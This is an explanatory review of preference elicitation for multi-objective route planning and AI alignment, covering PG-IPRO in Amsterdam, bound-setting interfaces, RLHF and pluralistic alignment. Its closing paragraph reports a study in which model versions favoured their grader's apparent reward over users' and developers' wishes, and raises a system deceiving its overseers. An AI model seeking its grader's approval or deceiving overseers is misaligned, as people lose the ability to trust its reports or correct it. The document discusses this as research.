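In all these methods, researchers decided which questions people had to answer. In the survey *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), Osika, Zatarain Salazar, Roijers and colleagues criticised this habit. They found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are and what support they need, and wrote that much of the work rests on researchers' assumptions or, at best, on anecdotes.

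Amsterdam's accessible route planner started with interviews. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city is developing the prototype for people with limited mobility as part of PEER, a European project running from October 2023 to September 2027. The planner's designers found participants through Cliëntenbelang, an organisation that represents people with disabilities. In *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning*, Speziali, Röpke and colleagues (2026) report that the people interviewed would interact with a planner only a couple of times and would often settle for a satisfactory route. PEER's user research also found that AI should assist with route planning while users keep control, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects.

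Speziali and colleagues, with Roijers as last author, designed the algorithm Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (PG-IPRO) for this kind of user. The user looks at a route and names the objective that should improve, or one that matters less. The algorithm searches for a route that fits the request, and the user chooses between the old route and the new one. The hotel guests in Cao and colleagues' model also take the initiative, but they state their priorities before they see an offer.

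One test problem is a journey through Osdorp-Midden, a district of Amsterdam. The two objectives are a short distance and few street crossings, and seven routes are Pareto-optimal.

| Length (m) | Crossings | Extra metres compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 568 | 8 | – |
| 574 | 7 | 6 |
| 586 | 6 | 12 |
| 603 | 5 | 17 |
| 703 | 4 | 100 |
| 928 | 3 | 225 |
| 1,335 | 2 | 407 |

PG-IPRO starts without this table. It first finds the two extreme routes, the shortest one and the one with the fewest crossings. Suppose it then shows the user the 603 m route with 5 crossings, and the user asks for fewer crossings. Any undiscovered route that meets the request must have fewer than 5 crossings and be shorter than 1,335 m, so the algorithm searches only within those limits. It builds routes street by street and drops a partial route as soon as even the best way to complete it would break a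 limit. Two of the seven routes qualify, and the search returns one of them.

If the result is 703 m with 4 crossings, the user decides whether avoiding one crossing is worth another 100 m. A user who accepts can ask again, and the only route left to find in that direction is 928 m with 3 crossings. A user who declines keeps the 603 m route and can stop there. The user never has to state a general exchange rate between metres and crossings, which in this district would range from 6 m to 407 m per crossing.

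When several unexplored regions would satisfy a request, PG-IPRO can choose the region closest to the current route, which gives small improvements, or aim halfway between the current route and the best possible result on the chosen objective. Speziali and colleagues used the halfway rule in their experiments.

### How PG-IPRO performed

The experiments compared PG-IPRO with the Gaussian-process elicitation method of Zintgraf and colleagues, which needs the complete Pareto front before the first query. On two artificial fronts of 30 options, with 300 simulated users, PG-IPRO found better options in the first few queries, and the Gaussian-process method then caught up. In Osdorp-Midden, with 50 simulated users and up to six queries each, PG-IPRO again found better options early, and the Gaussian-process method typically needed a couple more queries to match it. The waiting times differed much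 more. PG-IPRO took 4.7 seconds on average to produce a route, while computing the whole front took 70 seconds. A user would have to request about 15 routes from PG-IPRO to wait that long in total, and the interviews suggest that hardly anyone would.

The early lead is harder to interpret than the waiting times. In each round, the user gives PG-IPRO a comparison and a direction, but gives the Gaussian-process method only a comparison. Speziali and colleagues also restricted the Gaussian-process method to pairwise queries, which had done worst in that method's original simulations, so ranking might have narrowed the gap. Osdorp-Midden is a poor test of longer searches, because it has only seven routes and six pairwise comparisons are enough to show a user all of them.

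Speziali and colleagues also describe their simulated users' utility functions inconsistently. In the experimental section, each user has a weighted sum of S-shaped (sigmoid) curves, one per objective, so a crossing might matter a lot between 4 and 3 but hardly at all between 8 and 7. In the conclusion, they call the same functions linear, which would make every crossing count equally. The difference matters for the artificial fronts, because one of them curves so that, with linear utility, every user's favourite would lie at one of its two ends, making the search much easier than it appears. It matters less in Osdorp-Midden, where avoiding each additional crossing requires a larger sacrifice than the last, so each of the seven routes is best for some set of weights.

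That pattern may help explain an earlier result from the same city programme. In a bachelor's thesis that Roijers co-supervised, *Multi-Objective Optimization for Artificial Intelligence Systems using Interactive User Approach*, Mishra replaced the Gaussian process with logistic regression and Thompson sampling, much as in ITS. The simpler model performed about as well as the Gaussian process, although the sampling was slow.

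People with limited mobility influenced the design of PG-IPRO, but none of them took part in its tests. Speziali and colleagues plan studies with real users as part of PEER. Even a successful prototype may reach the public only indirectly. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Working with citizens to design an accessible route planner*, the designer Claudia Fonseca Pinhão says the city will not build and distribute its own planner, but wants to develop a data standard and good design practices that established route planners can adopt.

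### Real users who set their own limits

For now, the closest evidence on how well people do when they direct the search comes from a different system, described in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025). Users set a target and a strict limit for each objective. A doctor planning radiotherapy, for example, might require a bladder dose below 601 centigray and prefer one below 513. The user sees a few options, moves one of these bounds and gets new ones.

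Twenty-one participants from Mechanical Turk used this system and three others to choose pictures for a magazine cover, balancing realism against vivid colour to match an assigned goal. By the second round, they had found better pictures by setting bounds than with pairwise queries or full ranking, though both differences were only just significant. They also trusted the system more than the other three, but their average ratings on a five-point scale showed that it had a drawback.

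| Method | Mental effort | Ability to express preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Setting bounds | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Ranking the top three | 3.00 | 3.58 |
| Pairwise queries | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Full ranking | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Full ranking took the least effort here, whereas in the job-offer study people complained slightly more often about the effort it took. Ordering a few pictures is probably easier than ordering job offers described by three numbers. The gain in trust may not come from the bounds alone, because the system also searched just outside the user's limits for better options the user might have missed. When Chen and colleagues removed this feature, people kept searching longer after seeing a good picture.

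They also asked one expert to plan radiotherapy for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes per case. On a scale where the plans doctors had approved score 1, the expert averaged 1.11 by setting bounds and 0.80 to 0.82 with the other methods. One expert is even fewer than the two in Amsterdam, but the approved plans provided an outside standard of quality, which the traffic test lacked. Users of an everyday journey planner will answer only a couple of questions, so such demanding controls suit it less well. PG-IPRO requires less of them, because they only have to name an objective, without putting a number on it.

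## What this work offers for aligning AI with human values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Its objectives are vaguer and its stakes higher than in choosing a route, where the user knows what metres and crossings are and a poor choice does little harm. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides alignment into a technical question, how to encode values in an artificial agent, and a normative one, which values to encode. Preference elicitation mainly addresses the technical question, but it also touches on the normative one because it lets the user, rather than the engineer, choose the trade-off.

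### What Roijers has said, alone and with others

Speziali and colleagues, including Roijers, list "aligning AI to human ethical standards" as a possible further use of their route-planning algorithm, but they mention it only in one phrase of their conclusion and report no experiment on it. Roijers has also discussed AI and society in a podcast interview. According to the host's description of the episode, he suggests that aiming for "good enough" outcomes might be more practical and more ethical than chasing perfection.

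A technical relative of this idea appears in a paper that Roijers co-wrote. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, discuss satisficing agents, which stop at a satisfactory result. They cite a worry among AI safety researchers that an agent pushing one reward as high as possible may do damage if that reward doesn't fully match what people want. For an agent with a single reward, they suggest the utility function

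$$u_\omega=-\lvert\omega-R\rvert$$

where *R* is the total reward and ω is the satisfactory amount. If ω is 10, an agent that gathers 10 units of a resource scores 0 and one that gathers 15 scores −5. GUTS, which assumes that more is always better, would discard the option with 10 units. With several objectives the conflict is avoidable. An objective can simply stop adding utility above its threshold, so that the agent turns to the others.

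### The argument for separate objectives

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" that maximising a reward could account for all of intelligence and produce artificial general intelligence. They imagined an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number is the wrong kind of reward. The pebble story reminded them of a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips, and they consider the risks of building general intelligence by maximising a single number unacceptable. Roijers is one of the paper's twelve authors, so this is a joint position rather than a personal statement by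 him about catastrophic risk.

Their case for alignment has four steps:

1. Human values conflict. A self-driving car has to weigh travel time and energy use against possible harm to passengers, pedestrians, animals and property.
2. Nobody can state the right weights beforehand. The reasons for not fixing weights in a traffic problem apply here too, and in ethics even the experts disagree. Priorities also change during a system's life.
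3. People can judge concrete trade-offs once they see what each would lead to.
4. A system should therefore keep its objectives separate, show people the available trade-offs and ask when it is unsure.

The third step has the least evidence, since neither the job-offer study nor the traffic test could be used to check whether people's choices matched their own values. Ethical trade-offs are also harder to present to someone than a list of routes.

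Vamplew and colleagues turn the fourth step into a "review-and-adjust" cycle. If a deployed system does something undesirable although its predictions were right, people switch to another policy it has already learned, one with a different trade-off. If the predictions were wrong, the system needs more training, and if an objective was missing, engineers have to change the system itself. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, the system should hand the decision to a responsible person or shut down safely. If there is no time for either, it should act and report what it did so that people can review it.

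This works only if the system recognises its own uncertainty, which umap-UCB without a prior failed to do.

### How it differs from training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, also relies on comparisons. People see two outputs and pick the better one. A reward model then gives each output *x* a number *r*(*x*), fitted so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

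$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs with a high *r*. The formula has the same S-shape as the one in ITS, so the two methods differ more in what is learned from the answers than in the questions.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a cautious answer to a frank one. The reward model fits a reward gap of about 0.85 in favour of caution, and training pushes the language model towards caution for everyone, including the 30% who wanted frankness. The gap doesn't show whether the majority cared about safety, politeness or length. ITS starts from named objectives and learns how one user trades them off, so it could give the two groups different answers.

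RLHF has an advantage over ITS because the people comparing outputs can respond to qualities that no engineer thought to list, whereas ITS users see only the listed objectives.

Vamplew, Foale, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe two projects that trained language models on separate objectives. One used separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. In the other, researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model for each objective, then averaged the copies' parameters in proportions that suited the desired trade-off. This avoids training a new model for every user, but someone still has to find out which proportions a user wants.

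### Is a vector with a utility function still one objective?

Using several objectives makes it possible to express some tasks that a single reward based only on the current situation and action cannot. This partly answers the objection that, since utility is a single number, the whole approach is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains a proof that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind, called a Markov reward. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor may always turn left or always turn right, but should never mix the two. If both turns earn the same reward, mixing is just as good, and if one earns more, the other is no longer acceptable. The problem can be solved by counting left and right turns as two objectives and using the larger count as the utility. Ten left turns then score 10,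 while five of each score 5.

The critic can answer that the larger count is still one number, even if it is calculated at the end. Vamplew and colleagues give a stronger example, lexicographic preferences, in which even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. When the objectives vary continuously, no single-number utility function can represent such preferences. But GUTS also assigns a single number to every vector, so the example is also an objection to Roijers's own algorithms.

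The practical reply is more convincing. An engineer who sees only that traffic plan A has a utility of 14.6 can't tell that it barely reduces pollution, but the separate scores, (20, 2), make this clear. People can then change the utility function and choose another plan without repeating the learning. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case with one objective and a utility function that leaves it unchanged. Its main argument for the wider framework is that the user can make the final choice.

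### Preferences without reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that a preference is not a value. A preference ranks two options without recording why, and people construct their preferences from reasons that may support a different choice in a new situation. Two users of a route planner might both go an extra 100 metres to avoid a crossing, one out of fear of traffic and the other because a wheelchair can't manage the kerb. If the city lowered the kerb, only the wheelchair user would want to switch to the crossing, even though both had given the planner the same answers.

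Named objectives reduce this problem, since a planner with separate objectives for traffic and kerbs could tell the two users apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to model how people evaluate options by several standards, combine these where they can, and then choose.

People may not always be able to rank their options. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. GUTS would treat wavering answers as a sign that the two utilities are close. But if they were close, a slightly higher income in one country should settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

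Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer "incomparable", a response that researchers often discard. Their model gives each of the four possible answers a score based on the differences δ between the two options on *d* objectives:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | half the sum of the differences |
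| Second is better | minus half the sum |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ√*d* × the standard deviation of the differences + β |

The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. With two objectives and α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts "first is better" with a probability of 88% if the first option is 3 points better on both objectives. If it is 3 points better on one and 3 worse on the other, "incomparable" has a probability of 95%. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, that probability is still 78%. "Incomparable" answers show where objectives conflict but give little information about how a person would resolve the conflict, so a system that has to act still needs something like GUTS to find out. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with the properties they require gives a convex fitting problem when there are two or more objectives, so an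 algorithm may settle on a poor fit.

### Who chooses and measures the objectives?

No instrument measures honesty as easily as we can measure distance. If engineers leave out an objective or measure it badly, the user's answers can't correct the mistake.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial remedy for quantities that are hard to measure. A mining company can continue as usual or take a gamble that might make it break its contracts. For each estimate *h* of what a damaged reputation would cost, the utility is

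$$u_h=dq-c\,(p+h)$$

where *q* is the amount mined, *d* its price per unit, *p* the contractual penalty, and *c* is 1 if the company breaks a contract and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal operations earn $10 million. The gamble has an even chance of producing ore worth $24 million, or ore worth $2 million together with a broken contract and a $2 million penalty. Its average utility is 12 − *h*/2 million, so it beats normal operations only if *h* is below $4 million. The managers don't need an exact figure for their reputation, only a view on which side of $4 million it lies. The method still requires someone to have thought of reputation in the first place.

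Other researchers try to learn the objectives themselves from comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) have a teacher compare two stretches of behaviour under stated weights, and fit a reward for each objective to the answers. In tests on energy management and highway driving, their agent did better than one trained on the true rewards. An agent can therefore learn several objectives from comparisons in problems much larger than a bandit. But the teacher has to answer questions such as "which drive is better if safety counts for 70% and speed for 30%?", and Roijers doubts that people can handle such hypothetical weights.

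Drago and colleagues do not rely on stated weights, but they assume that the engineer knows how many objectives there are and tells the people making the comparisons what those objectives are. Both approaches therefore reduce the work of measuring objectives but leave much of the choice of objectives to the designer.

### From one user to many

ITS, GUTS and PG-IPRO each serve one user at a time, but an AI system may affect millions of people. Pluralistic alignment aims to account for people's differing values. *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests giving each person a utility function over shared objectives and combining these functions with a rule that is fair to everyone. Elicitation could supply the individual functions, but people would still have to choose the rule.

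In the earlier example of invented traffic plans, the user puts a weight of 0.7 on waiting time and 0.3 on pollution. A second user reverses these weights. Plan A scores 14.6 for the first user and 7.4 for the second, plan C scores 7.4 for the first and 14.6 for the second, and plan B scores 9 for both. The table compares a plain average with two rules from the literature on fairness.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
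|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Generalised Gini, with 80% of the weight on the worse-off user | 8.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 10.4 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

Only the Gini rule picks the balanced plan, and it wouldn't if it put 75% of the weight on the worse-off user. Asking more questions about waiting time and pollution can't settle which rule is right. The Gini rule also treats 9 points as the same benefit for both users, and comparisons that each user makes separately cannot establish that.

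Users might not answer honestly, either. If the first user exaggerates and answers as though the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, plan A's Gini score rises to 9.6 and plan A beats plan B, as this user wanted. GUTS accounts only for random errors, so it doesn't protect against strategic answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregating preferences as a goal partly because of such incentives. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each AI system's role instead. Elicitation could inform those negotiations, but it can't replace them.

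In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues present an algorithm that trains a policy for each group of people with similar priorities, rather than one for everyone or one for each person. People compare two courses of action, saying which better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which they prefer overall. From their answers, the algorithm learns a shared meaning for each value and groups people who give the values similar weights. Roijers was not involved in this work.

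In a simulated fire, 15 artificial firefighters differed in how they weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. They had five sets of weights, but the algorithm usually sorted them into four groups. On average, a group's weights reproduced 96.8% of a member's comparisons. In a driving problem with 28 artificial people and three values, the average was 90.8%. The artificial people in both problems all had linear utility. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, which is plausible for comfort in a car but much less so for justice.

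The number of objectives is a further obstacle. *A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* notes that most algorithms in the field are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. A widely used psychological theory of basic human values includes ten values. GUTS already struggled with six objectives, and people in the Amsterdam interviews were willing to interact only a couple of times.

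### Does the system act on the preference?

Learning what people want does not guarantee that a trained system will pursue it. In a bandit, acting on those preferences is trivial because the agent just pulls the arm with the highest utility. Larger problems often require a neural network that takes the preference weights as an input and is supposed to adjust its behaviour to them.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether such networks do. They trained agents on three video games, ran each game's selected agent with 30 different sets of weights, and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the agent's result on it. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always brought a better result.

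| Game | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | combinations 0.87, dropping pieces 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Battle arena | experience 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | avoiding death 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |

The Tetris agent responded well when the researchers changed the weights mid-game to favour rotation alone, and it soon began rotating pieces more often. In Snake, however, more weight on corpses led to worse results on corpses. If an agent really maximised the weighted sum, raising the weight on one objective and shrinking the others in proportion would never worsen its result on that objective. The learning must therefore have gone wrong somewhere, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the reward.

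Expected utility, a common measure of quality, did not reveal this problem because it takes, for each set of weights, the best result the agent achieved under any weights. In the battle arena, an agent with no preference input scored 2.31, while one that responded to weights scored 1.69. Users might be better off with the higher-scoring agent at first, but if they disliked what it did, changing their stated preference would have no effect.

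Even a system that does respond may be pursuing something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that later versions of an OpenAI model, from a training run without safety training, sided more with what they believed their grader rewarded than with what users or developers wanted. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme form of this problem, in which a superintelligent system deceives its overseers. They argue that trying to oversee it is still better than not trying, and that separate objectives would make such a system more transparent. But a value vector shows only what the system predicts for each objective. A system that pursues its grader's approval could report accurate predictions and still choose its actions for another reason.
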